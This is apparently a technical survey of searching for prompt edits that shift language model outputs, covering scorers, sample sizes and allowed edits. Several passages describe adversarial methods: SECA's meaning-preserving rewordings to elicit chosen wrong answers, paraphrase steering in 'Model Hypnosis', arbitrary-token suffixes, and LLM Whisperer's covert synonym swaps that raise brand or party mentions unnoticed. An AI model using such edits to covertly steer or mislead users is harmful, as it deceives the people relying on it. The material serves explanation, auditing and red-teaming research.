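# Searching for prompt edits that shift a language model's output characteristics

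## What it means to search for a prompt edit

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to other text, called its prompt. Small changes to the prompt can shift measurable properties of the replies, such as how toxic or gloomy they are, how far they lean to one political side, or how often they name a certain brand. A prompt-edit search looks systematically for such a change, which can range from deleting one word to rewording every sentence. The searcher decides beforehand what to measure and which edits qualify, then tries candidates until one produces the desired shift.

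Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) give a simple example in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scored each story with a sentiment classifier (a program that rates how positive or negative a text is). Many stories were very negative and some were positive, and the average score was below zero, on the negative side. When they deleted "horrible" and ran the prompt another 100 times, the average rose above zero, although many stories were still negative.

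The result of this search depends heavily on its goal, even though "horrible" was an obvious word to suspect. Goethals and colleagues wanted stories that were positive on average, and deleting the word achieves that. If they had wanted very negative stories to become very rare, the same deletion would have fallen short, and the search would have ended with a different edit or with none.

### The parts of a search

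Every search of this kind has the same seven parts, whatever the method.

| Part | Symbol | In the dog-story example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | $x_0$ | "Create a horrible short story about a dog" |
| Model | $M$ | GPT-2 |
| Scorer, which gives one output a number | $s(y)$ | the sentiment classifier |
| Statistic over sampled outputs | $S(x)$ | average sentiment of 100 stories |
| Allowed edits, or search space | $\mathcal{X}$ | prompts with some words missing |
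| Size of an edit | $d(x_0, x)$ | number of missing words |
| Goal | $\tau$ | an average above zero |

The output attribute is the property the scorer measures. A scorer can be a classifier, another language model or a person. In the dog story, the scorer is given only the output, so the gloomy word in the prompt cannot directly affect the score.

The statistic deserves as much thought as the scorer. An average works well for sentiment, where every story falls somewhere on a scale, but badly for toxicity. If a prompt leads to toxic text in 3 or 4 outputs out of 100, the average barely changes. A developer will care instead about the attribute rate, which is the share of outputs that the scorer marks as toxic, and the sensible goal is to bring it to practically zero.

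### Two ways to state the problem

With these parts in place, most searches take one of two forms. Let $S(x)$ rise as the outputs move in the wanted direction. The smallest-edit form is

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; d(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x) \ge \tau,$$

that is, find the least change that takes the statistic past the threshold. The largest-shift form swaps the objective and the constraint:

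$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; S(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x_0, x) \le \varepsilon,$$

so the edit has a budget $\varepsilon$, and the aim is to move the outputs as far as the budget permits. Where size is a count of words, the two forms meet: the smallest edit that reaches $\tau$ has $k$ words, where $k$ is the lowest budget at which the largest shift reaches $\tau$.

The dog story is a variant of the smallest-edit search. Goethals and colleagues look for irreducible edits. An edit is irreducible if it reaches the goal but no smaller part of it does, which is a weaker requirement than being the smallest. Suppose that deleting "horrible" works, and that deleting "short" and "dog" together works but deleting either alone does not. Both edits are irreducible, but only deleting "horrible" is smallest. A search for irreducible edits can therefore return several valid answers of different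 sizes.

In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) formulated the smallest-edit problem for language models. They measure an edit's size by counting operations, each of which blanks out a stretch of the prompt and has another model fill the gap. Their scorer compares the new response with the original, for instance by estimating how likely the two are to contradict each other. In one example, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" in a question led the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to give the opposite answer.

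For the largest-shift form, *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from work on image classifiers, in which an attacker alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, while keeping the altered picture within a small distance of the original. Text has no obvious counterpart to that distance. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and the same question with 3p are very similar strings but have different answers. *SECA* therefore replaces the distance with a yes-or-no test of semantic equivalence, which a rewording passes if it and the original prompt each imply the other. Among the rewordings that pass, it searches for one that maximises the probability of a chosen wrong answer. Without the test, the problem is trivial, because putting "Respond falsely:" in front of the question would probably be enough to get the wrong answer.

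Harmless rewording can reverse a model's answer. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) placed a six-sentence story about a morning walk before an unrelated moral question. By choosing a paraphrase for each sentence of the story and leaving the question unchanged, they moved Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from answering "no" with 94% probability to answering "yes" with 99.93% probability. They found the same susceptibility in larger models and in frontier models that reason before answering.

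"Horrible", by contrast, is part of what the user requested, so deleting it changes the request, and the new prompt is not a paraphrase of the old one. Both cases are prompt edits, but a shift caused by changing the request is a different kind of finding from one caused by rewording it.

### Sampling, probabilities and access

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, commonly by

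$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}.$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, a process called sampling. Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens and makes the outputs more alike, while raising it spreads the probability out. Two runs of the same prompt can differ from the first token and produce quite different stories, so we can learn little about a prompt from a single output.

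The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In principle, the attribute rate can be computed exactly by summing $P(y \mid x)$ over every output that the scorer would mark. For a story, that sum has far too many terms to compute, so the searcher samples some outputs and counts the marked ones to get a noisy estimate. For a one-token answer, the sum has only a few terms. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's questions permit two answers, and with models that answer straight away they could read both probabilities directly. They work with the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which shows the size of changes near 0% and 100% more clearly than percentages do. On that scale, the shift in the walking-story example runs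 from about −2.8 to about 7.3.

How much of this a searcher can see depends on the access that the model's owner gives:

- With outputs only, as through an ordinary chat window, the searcher can sample and score and nothing else.
- With output probabilities, the searcher can also detect an edit that nudges the model without yet changing what it usually writes.
- With the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, the searcher can compute gradients, which indicate how a slight change at each position of the input would alter the output.

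*SECA* needs the probability of an answer token. A later paper, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), adapts the same search to open-ended answers and adds a version that needs only the model's outputs, in which a judge model grades each response with a whole number. These grades are coarse, so two rewordings with slightly different effects may well get the same grade, which leaves the search no basis for choosing between them.

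### From document classifiers to generated text

The idea predates chatbots. In 2014, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* considered the classifiers that firms use to keep their advertisements off pages with adult content. A publisher whose page is blocked will want to know why. Martens and Provost explain the decision with a set of words $E$ in the document $D$ such that removing all of them changes the predicted class, but removing only some of them does not. For one page, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

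A short list of the words to which a classifier gives most weight may not explain most of its individual decisions. When Martens and Provost tried this approach on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words, they needed more than 2,000 of the top-weighted words to account for even half of the decisions. The classifier often labels different pages "adult" because of different words, and this remains the best argument for explaining decisions one at a time.

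Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, carried the approach to automated decisions about people. Their standard example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. A statement of this type is a counterfactual explanation. It describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently, and the applicant can use it without knowing anything about the inside of the system. To find that world, Wachter and colleagues minimise

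$$\lambda \,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ the wanted result and $d$ the distance from the real case. They raise $\lambda$ step by step until the result is close enough to $y'$.

They also ran into two difficulties that the method still has. The first is that the result depends on how distance is measured. For a law student with an entrance-exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, they looked for the nearest case with an average predicted result. Plain Euclidean distance gave an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4. For the same student and classifier, rescaling each variable by its usual spread gave a score of 33.0 and left the grades unchanged. The second difficulty is that the nearest case may be impossible. An early run proposed −0.65 as a value for race, a variable that could only be 0 or 1. Similarly, a prompt edit can produce gibberish.

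Wachter and colleagues pointed out that an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, is essentially a counterfactual. People who explain models and people who attack them have been solving closely related problems, and they still are in prompt editing.

Two systems from 2021 introduced fluent rewriting, though still for classifiers. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) describes MiCE, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to blank out and a trained editor model to fill the gaps so that the prediction flips to a chosen alternative. The size of an edit is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the original, so deleting "horrible" from an eight-word prompt has size 0.125. On film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction with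 edits averaging 0.17. On multiple-choice reading questions, it flipped about 92%, with edits averaging 0.33. The classifiers were RoBERTa models, which are small by present standards.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits first and then selects among them to suit the purpose. It uses a GPT-2 model trained to produce many varied edits of a sentence, with codes to request specific kinds, such as negations or insertions. Unlike a search only for edits that flip the prediction, this method also keeps edits that should have flipped it but did not. For example, the paper's sentiment classifier rated "It is great for kids" as positive, and still did when "kids" was changed to "no one".

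Luss and colleagues then moved from labels to generated responses in 2024 with *CELL your Model*. Goethals and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs, but *CELL your Model* did so about eighteen months earlier. The newer work's main advance seems to be its use of a statistic over repeated runs, where the formula in *CELL your Model* treats the reply to each prompt as one fixed response.

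Goethals and colleagues list four reasons why the older methods do not carry over unchanged. First, a classifier returns a label, but a language model returns a whole document, so someone has to supply a scorer that defines what counts as a change in the output. Second, Martens and Provost could treat a page as an unordered bag of words, but a prompt has grammar, so "the dog chased the woman" and "the woman chased the dog" differ even though they contain the same words. Third, removing a word from a bag sets its count to zero, but in a prompt one can delete the word, replace it with a blank or substitute a synonym, and a blank indicates to the model that something is missing. Fourth, the output varies randomly between runs, so it may lose the attribute even when the prompt has not been edited.

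Randomness also multiplies the number of calls a search needs. A 100-word prompt contains 161,700 different sets of three words, so testing each set on a classifier takes 161,700 calls. Testing each with 100 sampled outputs takes about 16 million. Nearly all practical methods are designed to avoid making that many calls.

### What people want from an edit

The original purpose of searching for a prompt edit is to explain which part of a prompt led to a certain kind of output. If a model leans to one political side whatever the prompt, no small edit will remove the leaning, and the search will find nothing. Goethals and colleagues reasonably consider that result informative, since it suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than the wording.

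An auditor instead worries about how badly a model could behave under wording that an ordinary user might choose, which calls for the largest-shift form. Goethals and colleagues also suggest using their explanations in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures before someone else does.

Knowing which words in a prompt cause an unwanted output characteristic is not enough to determine how to fix the prompt. Removing "horrible" from a request for a horrible story about a dog makes the stories more positive, but the user no longer gets the horrible story they wanted. It is unclear whether GPT-2 could have produced such a story without consistently negative sentiment. A repair has to preserve the task, so it is often a paraphrase of the words that cause the problem.

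Prompt edits can also be used for covert manipulation. Many people now take prompts from libraries, suggestion buttons or services that promise to improve what they have typed. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied how a dishonest supplier could exploit that trust. They raised the likelihood that a model would mention a target, such as a brand or a political party, by as much as 78 percentage points by swapping a few words for synonyms. The supplier in their scenario cannot change the model's weights or system prompt, and only needs to test prompts on the model beforehand. Participants in their user study could not tell the altered prompts from the originals.

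A service that searches for prompt edits would advertise itself as prompt optimisation, and the two activities share techniques. Prompt optimisation usually means tuning an instruction so that a model gets more answers right across a set of tasks, as scored against known correct answers. The tuned prompt may look nothing like the original. A prompt-edit search typically starts from one particular prompt and stays close to it, and the attribute it changes need not be good or bad. For example, the attribute might be how often a laptop recommendation mentions Apple, which has no correct value.

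## Measuring the output attribute

A search compares prompts by their scores, so a flaw in the scorer can lead it to the wrong edit. If a toxicity classifier penalises slang, for example, the search may settle on an edit that lowers the score by making the model write more formally but no less hatefully.

### What each scorer misreads

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled. For years the standard one was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and collects its known errors. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because it names an identity. The service flags African-American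 English too often, treats replies that argue against hate as hateful, and misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Jigsaw also normalised the score against a set of comments that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% probability that a reader would object. Researchers often chose their own cut-off for "toxic" and did not report it. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular collection of test prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. If such an update happened during a search, the searcher could mistake a change in the scorer for an effect of a prompt edit.

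A downloadable classifier, such as the RoBERTa model that Goethals and colleagues used for toxicity, avoids that risk because its weights stay fixed, but it can still be biased. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless posts in African-American English more often than posts in standard American English at every cut-off, so changing the cut-off would not remove the bias.

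The simplest sentiment scorers are word lists. Goethals and colleagues scored generated stories with VADER, which adds up the positive and negative values of the words it recognises, with adjustments for negation and emphasis. It then squeezes the total $x$ into the range from −1 to 1 by a formula that *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) sets out:

$$S = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}.$$

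A total of 4 gives a score of 0.72 and a total of 20 gives 0.98, so long texts tend to score near one end of the scale. In one example from Goethals and colleagues, the average negativity of ten stories was 0.96 with one model and 0.99 with another, and masking two sentences of the prompt reduced both averages to 0.00. An average of 0.00 could equally come from ten neutral stories or from five cheerful and five gloomy ones.

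VADER's score also depends more on what happens in a text than on the feeling the text conveys. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested VADER on short scenes that express an emotion without naming it, and on neutral texts. Words such as "death" and "withdrawal" moved the score, and so did technical words such as "error" and "block". VADER would probably score a tender story about an old dog's last day as negative.

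Neural classifiers take context into account and come somewhat closer to human judgement. In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), their scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.75, against about 0.70 for word lists. They also make different errors from word lists. *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) found that they classify neutral text as positive or negative, overreact to offensive words and overlook polite complaints. It helps to check an edit with a second scorer of a different type. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) compared a small classifier with three large language models on product reviews and found that only about 24% of their errors overlapped. The three language models behaved similarly, so a second language model would have been a weaker check.

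Political leaning is harder to score. Goethals and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B continue news headlines, then labelled the resulting articles left, centre or right with PoliticalBiasBERT, a news classifier. Such classifiers are unreliable on unfamiliar sources. One in *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) distinguished left from right with 75.4% accuracy on articles from two outlets absent from its training data.

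Language models can label political leaning too, but they may confuse a text's subject with its slant. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) found that GPT models associated climate change with Democrats and immigration with Republicans, regardless of the article's position. If PoliticalBiasBERT has the same weakness, the effects of some of Goethals and colleagues' edits are ambiguous. Masking "Trump" in one headline reduced the number of OLMo's articles classified as right-leaning from 8 in 10 to none, but this may have been because the slant changed or because the articles were no longer about Trump.

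Lin and colleagues counted a response as mentioning Apple if it contained any word from a short list that included "MacBook". This count is exact, but it treats "avoid the MacBook" the same as "buy the MacBook", so they also checked it with human participants. In five of six product categories, participants who read responses to the altered prompts were more likely to pick the target brand, notice it or name it as the top recommendation. Participants were less likely to notice a brand that came later in the response.

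### How scorer errors distort a shift

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of outputs truly has the attribute, and that the scorer marks a share $a$ of those and, wrongly, a share $b$ of the rest. The measured attribute rate is

$$r = a\pi + b(1 - \pi).$$

If an edit changes $\pi$, the share of outputs with the attribute, but not the scorer's true positive rate $a$ or false positive rate $b$, the measured shift is $(a - b)$ times the real shift. A scorer that is right 75% of the time, both on outputs with the attribute and on outputs without it, measures half the real shift.

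False alarms matter most when the attribute is rare. With a true rate of 1%, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.02$, the scorer marks 2.9% of outputs, and about two thirds of those marks are wrong. An edit that removed all toxicity would lower the measured rate only to 2%. An edit can also change $b$ by shifting the dialect or topic of the outputs, which can move the measured rate even when the true rate stays the same. Because a search selects edits that move the score, it will tend to find such edits. A person should read some marked and unmarked outputs from both prompts before anyone relies on the result.

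As in the dog story, the scorer should normally see only the output. If it also read the prompt, deleting a hateful word from the prompt would lower the score even when the output stayed the same. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) follows the same rule. However, some replies make sense only alongside the question. "Yes, all of them", for example, could be harmless or monstrous. If the scorer needs this context, we can give it the original prompt with both sets of outputs, so that it never sees the edited prompt.

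### Language models as judges

When no ready-made classifier covers an attribute, a language model usually acts as the judge. It reads the output together with an instruction and returns a verdict, which is partly random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict on that question. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. This was a hard test because the answers were deliberately close in quality.

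The wording of the judge's instruction also affects its verdicts. When Yagubyan reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This is weak evidence because it covers so few cases and only two older models from one company. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a larger test, with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw each item twice under one instruction and twice under a rewording of it. To isolate the loss of agreement due to rewording, they subtracted each judge's agreement with itself under identical wording from its agreement across the two wordings.

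| Judge's task | Agreement lost to rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Say whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. After they accounted for similarities between judges from the same company, only the first two losses clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the first loss came from the five-point scale. It fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", so a searcher who needs an attribute rate should probably ask for a yes or no. Some recent judges are steadier. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Kimi K3 lost 7.2, while the old 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 33.2. The study included no OpenAI models.

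Some researchers argue that rigid answer matching exaggerates prompt sensitivity and that a judge reduces it, which makes the judge's stability more important. The searcher can at least fix the judge's instruction before the search and rescore the winning edit under a second wording. For estimating an attribute rate, repeating each verdict is usually less useful than using the same calls to judge new outputs, which averages out the randomness of both the judge and the model under test. Yagubyan needed 11 repeats, on average, for the majority verdict to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time.

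### Choosing a statistic

The searcher next has to reduce the scores to one figure per prompt. Besides the mean and the attribute rate, there are two options for cases where only the worst outputs matter: the tail probability, which is the share of outputs above a high cut-off, and the average score of the worst tenth. In an invented example with toxicity scores for 100 outputs per prompt, these statistics favour different edits:

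| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 at 0.10, 6 at 0.95 | 0.151 | 6% | 0.61 |
| Edit A | 94 at 0.02, 6 at 0.95 | 0.076 | 6% | 0.58 |
| Edit B | 100 at 0.14 | 0.140 | 0% | 0.14 |

A search on the mean would choose edit A, which halves the mean but leaves every toxic output in place. A search on either of the other two measures would choose edit B, although it barely changes the mean.

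More elaborate tail statistics need far more data. Zhou estimated the tail index, which describes how slowly scores become rarer as they get more extreme, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding noise to the model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. The scorer, Detoxify, also distorted the estimated shape of the tail, because its scores cannot exceed 1 and clearly toxic outputs cluster just below that limit.

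Log-odds suit two-way choices, but they can mislead a search because they give heavy weight to changes near 0% and 100%. An edit that raises the attribute rate from 0.1% to 5% adds 4.0 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.4. A search for the largest shift in log-odds would therefore select the first edit. A developer who wants different answers would prefer the second, because it moves the rate about twice as far and is the only one that changes which answer is more likely.

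### How many outputs to sample

An attribute rate from a few outputs is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates when the scorer has marked a share $\hat p$ of $n$ outputs:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Goethals and colleagues sampled ten articles per headline. For a headline with 8 right-leaning articles out of 10, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. For toxicity they sampled 100 outputs per prompt, and their threshold of 5 in 100 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.11.

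Fisher's exact test can compare two prompts by giving the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the edit had no effect. In the headline about Trump, masking "RFK" reduced Llama's right-leaning articles from 8 in 10 to 3 in 10, so 11 of the 20 articles leaned right. Of the 167,960 ways to distribute 11 right-leaning articles among 20, 11,720 give a gap at least this large in either direction, so $p$ is about 0.07. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count from 8 in 10 to none, for which $p$ is about 0.0007. Both edits counted as successes because they brought the count below 5 in 10, but the evidence for the second is far stronger. These values assume a single edit chosen in advance, and a search that tries many edits will produce more false positives.

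A threshold close to the starting rate is riskier still. In the toxicity experiment, OLMo produced toxic text in 6 of 100 outputs for one prompt, and an edit counted as a success if it brought the count below 5. If the true rate is 6%, an edit with no effect will meet that threshold about 28% of the time.

Rare attributes need large samples. Over the prompts that Goethals and colleagues tested, 0.6% of OLMo's outputs were toxic. At that rate, 100 outputs will contain no toxic text more often than not, and it takes about 500 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Detecting a change is harder than seeing a case. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each prompt needs roughly

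$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

outputs.

| Rate before | Rate after | Outputs needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.6% | 0.3% | 7,800 |

Lin and colleagues chose their sample size by experiment. For 16 combinations of prompt, target and model, they collected two sets of 500 responses and found that the share mentioning the target differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two sets. They then collected 1,000 responses per prompt. The pilot is weak evidence of precision at rates near 50%, where two independent sets of 500 would typically differ by about 3 points. In most of the pilot combinations, the responses probably mentioned the target almost always or almost never. Even with 1,000 responses, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way,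 which is small enough to detect the large shifts they report but too large to confirm a 2-point gain on a single prompt.

### Cheap stand-ins

A searcher can afford a thousand outputs for a handful of prompts, but not for every candidate. One prompt in Lin and colleagues' study had 6,144 versions with different synonyms, which would have required more than six million responses. They ranked the versions by a stand-in, a quantity that is cheap to compute and should move with the attribute. Theirs was a loss,

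$$\ell(x) = -\log P(\text{the reply to } x \text{ begins with a target word}),$$

which they could compute from the model's probabilities without generating a reply. They sampled responses only for the version with the lowest loss.

Where the original prompt led to a mention of the brand in 0.1% to 50% of responses, the chosen version raised the rate by an average of 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model. A recommendation rarely has to open with the brand name, so a version with a mediocre loss may produce more mentions later in the response. The sampled rate was also partly a proxy, since it usually included only mentions in the first 64 tokens. In one prompt about games consoles, replacing "ultimate" with "superior" and "diverse" with "dissimilar" raised mentions of Xbox by 32.9 points within 64 tokens and by 55.9 points in long replies.

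Researchers most often estimate the attribute rate from the probability of the first answer token. The two are equal when the whole answer is one token, which let Boix-Adsera and Tessler measure 12,000 random prompts for each combination of model, cue and question. They can differ when the model writes a sentence first. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat's most probable first token pointed to a different option from its written answer in 51.4% of multiple-choice questions. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two causes. The model may start with "I believe the answer is", which puts the letter later, or it may use "A" as the first word of a sentence rather than as an option letter.

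In newer models, the first token is still an unreliable measure of the full answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one first token, yet is about as accurate when forced to start with another. An edit could therefore change the first token without changing the substance of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), changing a model's internal state produced the correct first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases where the model had failed, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

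One can read a judge model's score from its token probabilities or use the number it writes. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that written scores improved steadily across generations of GPT models, while probability-based scores did not. By the GPT-5 generation, written scores also worked better than probability-based ones on subjective tasks.

A stand-in is therefore safest for shortening the list of candidates. The searcher can then sample full outputs for several finalists, since the candidate with the best stand-in value may not move the attribute most.

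## Deciding which edits are allowed

After choosing the scorer and the sample size, the searcher decides which edited prompts count as candidates. This choice determines how to interpret a successful edit.

### Kinds of edit

Here are eight kinds of edit, applied to the dog-story prompt:

| Kind of edit | Example | What the searcher learns if the outputs shift |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | "Create a short story about a dog" | The outputs depended on the missing word |
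| Masking | "Create a ____ short story about a dog" | The same, with the gap left visible |
| Replacing with a synonym | "Create a dreadful short story about a dog" | The choice between near-equal words matters |
| Rewording a sentence | "Write a short, horrible tale about a dog" | Wording alone can move the outputs |
| Free rewriting | "Let a dog tell a nasty little story" | How far the outputs move when the request may change too |
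| Typos and formatting | "create a horrible short stroy about a dog" | Surface details matter |
| Adding irrelevant text | "The sky was pale. Create a horrible short story about a dog" | Unrelated context can steer the model |
| Adding arbitrary tokens | "Create a horrible short story about a dog }}vq;;" | Some input has this effect, even if nobody would type it |

Deleting and masking both remove information, but a deletion can also break the sentence. For example, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a" may produce odd stories whatever word was deleted. Goethals and colleagues mostly replaced words with underscores and got comparable results with dedicated mask tokens. They also masked whole sentences in one experiment, and they suggest masking only pronouns and sensitive attributes when studying bias, or whole documents in a long business prompt.

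Text that looks irrelevant may be a hint. In one of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's settings, the prompt includes invented request metadata before asking whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. The metadata has a "priority" field with values from 1 to 6. In their example for Qwen3-14B, this field accounts for a large share of the predicted effect, and the prompt that pushes the model towards 5 has a priority of 5. Their lists of animals are more clearly irrelevant, because no animal is also an answer.

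### How many candidates there are

A searcher could delete or mask any of $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of words in a prompt of $n$ words. That is 255 sets for the eight-word dog prompt and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for a 100-word prompt. Larger units give far fewer sets. A 100-word prompt with five sentences has only 31 sets of sentences to mask.

For synonyms, the count is a product. If position $i$ has $m_i$ options, including the original word, the number of versions is

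$$\prod_{i} m_i .$$

A prompt in which eleven words have two options each and one word has three would have 6,144 versions, the number Lin and colleagues report for one of their prompts. Rewording whole sentences gives far more. Boix-Adsera and Tessler wrote a story of 20 sentences with 10 versions of each, which makes $10^{20}$ possible stories. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about three billion years. Their typo setting, with six versions of each sentence, has about $4 \times 10^{15}$ prompts. Allowing arbitrary tokens gives even more, since ten free positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about $10^{47}$ strings.

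When a prompt can be rewritten freely, the allowed versions can't all be listed, and the searcher can only test whether a proposed prompt is allowed. A search can therefore handle paraphrase in two ways. In their experiments, Boix-Adsera and Tessler fix a list of paraphrases beforehand and search only within it. *SECA* treats paraphrase as a constraint and uses a checker to test each promising candidate during the search.

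A fixed list is much easier to vet. The $10^{20}$ stories are all built from 200 sentences, which one person could read in a few minutes. Boix-Adsera and Tessler print all of them, and some differ slightly in meaning. Sunlight that "filtered" through the canopy in one version "poured" or "cascaded" through it in others, and the "weathered" bench becomes "rickety" or "dilapidated". These differences hardly weaken their main finding, because details like the condition of the bench have no bearing on the moral question that follows. They would matter much more if the reworded sentences were the request itself, because twenty small changes of meaning could add up to a large one.

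### What counts as the smallest edit

Researchers often say they want a "minimal" edit, but they use the word in at least four senses. It can mean the fewest changed words, the smallest edit distance (counted here in characters inserted, deleted or substituted), the smallest change in meaning, or irreducibility.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Write a story about a soldier who died in the war" and the goal is an average sentiment above zero. All four edits below achieve this, but changing only "died" to "dined" or only "war" to "bar" does not.

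| New ending | Words changed or added | Characters changed | Irreducible | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "who sang in the war" | 1 | 4 | Yes | Large |
| "who dined in the bar" | 2 | 2 | Yes | Very large |
| "who gave his life in the war" | 3 | 12 | Yes | Small |
| "who sang in the bar" | 2 | 5 | No | Very large |

A search for the fewest changed words returns "sang". A search for the smallest edit distance returns "dined" with "bar", which is the furthest from what the user wanted. A search for the smallest change of meaning returns "gave his life", although that is the largest edit by the other two measures. Requiring irreducibility excludes only the last row, because "sang" is enough without also changing a word to "bar". If we counted replaced stretches of text, as *CELL your Model* does, "sang" and "gave his life" would tie at one each.

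The best sense depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an explanation will usually prefer few words, because a short list is easy to understand. Someone repairing a prompt should prefer the smallest change of meaning. Irreducibility ensures that every part of the edit is needed, but it is laborious to verify. A four-word edit has 14 smaller non-empty subsets, and the searcher has to show that each of them fails. Because the outputs are random, the searcher can only estimate whether each one does.

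### Similar prompts and equivalent prompts

Any search that keeps the meaning fixed needs a test of meaning, and counting shared words is not an adequate one. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. Wahle counts "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases, though they share no words. Deleting only the word "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

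A common improvement is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Lin and colleagues used it to check their edits. Prompts that differed only by synonyms scored close to 1, paraphrases scored lower, and prompts about different products scored lower again. The synonym edits with the largest effects did not have the lowest similarity, which is some evidence that a drift in meaning was not what made them work.

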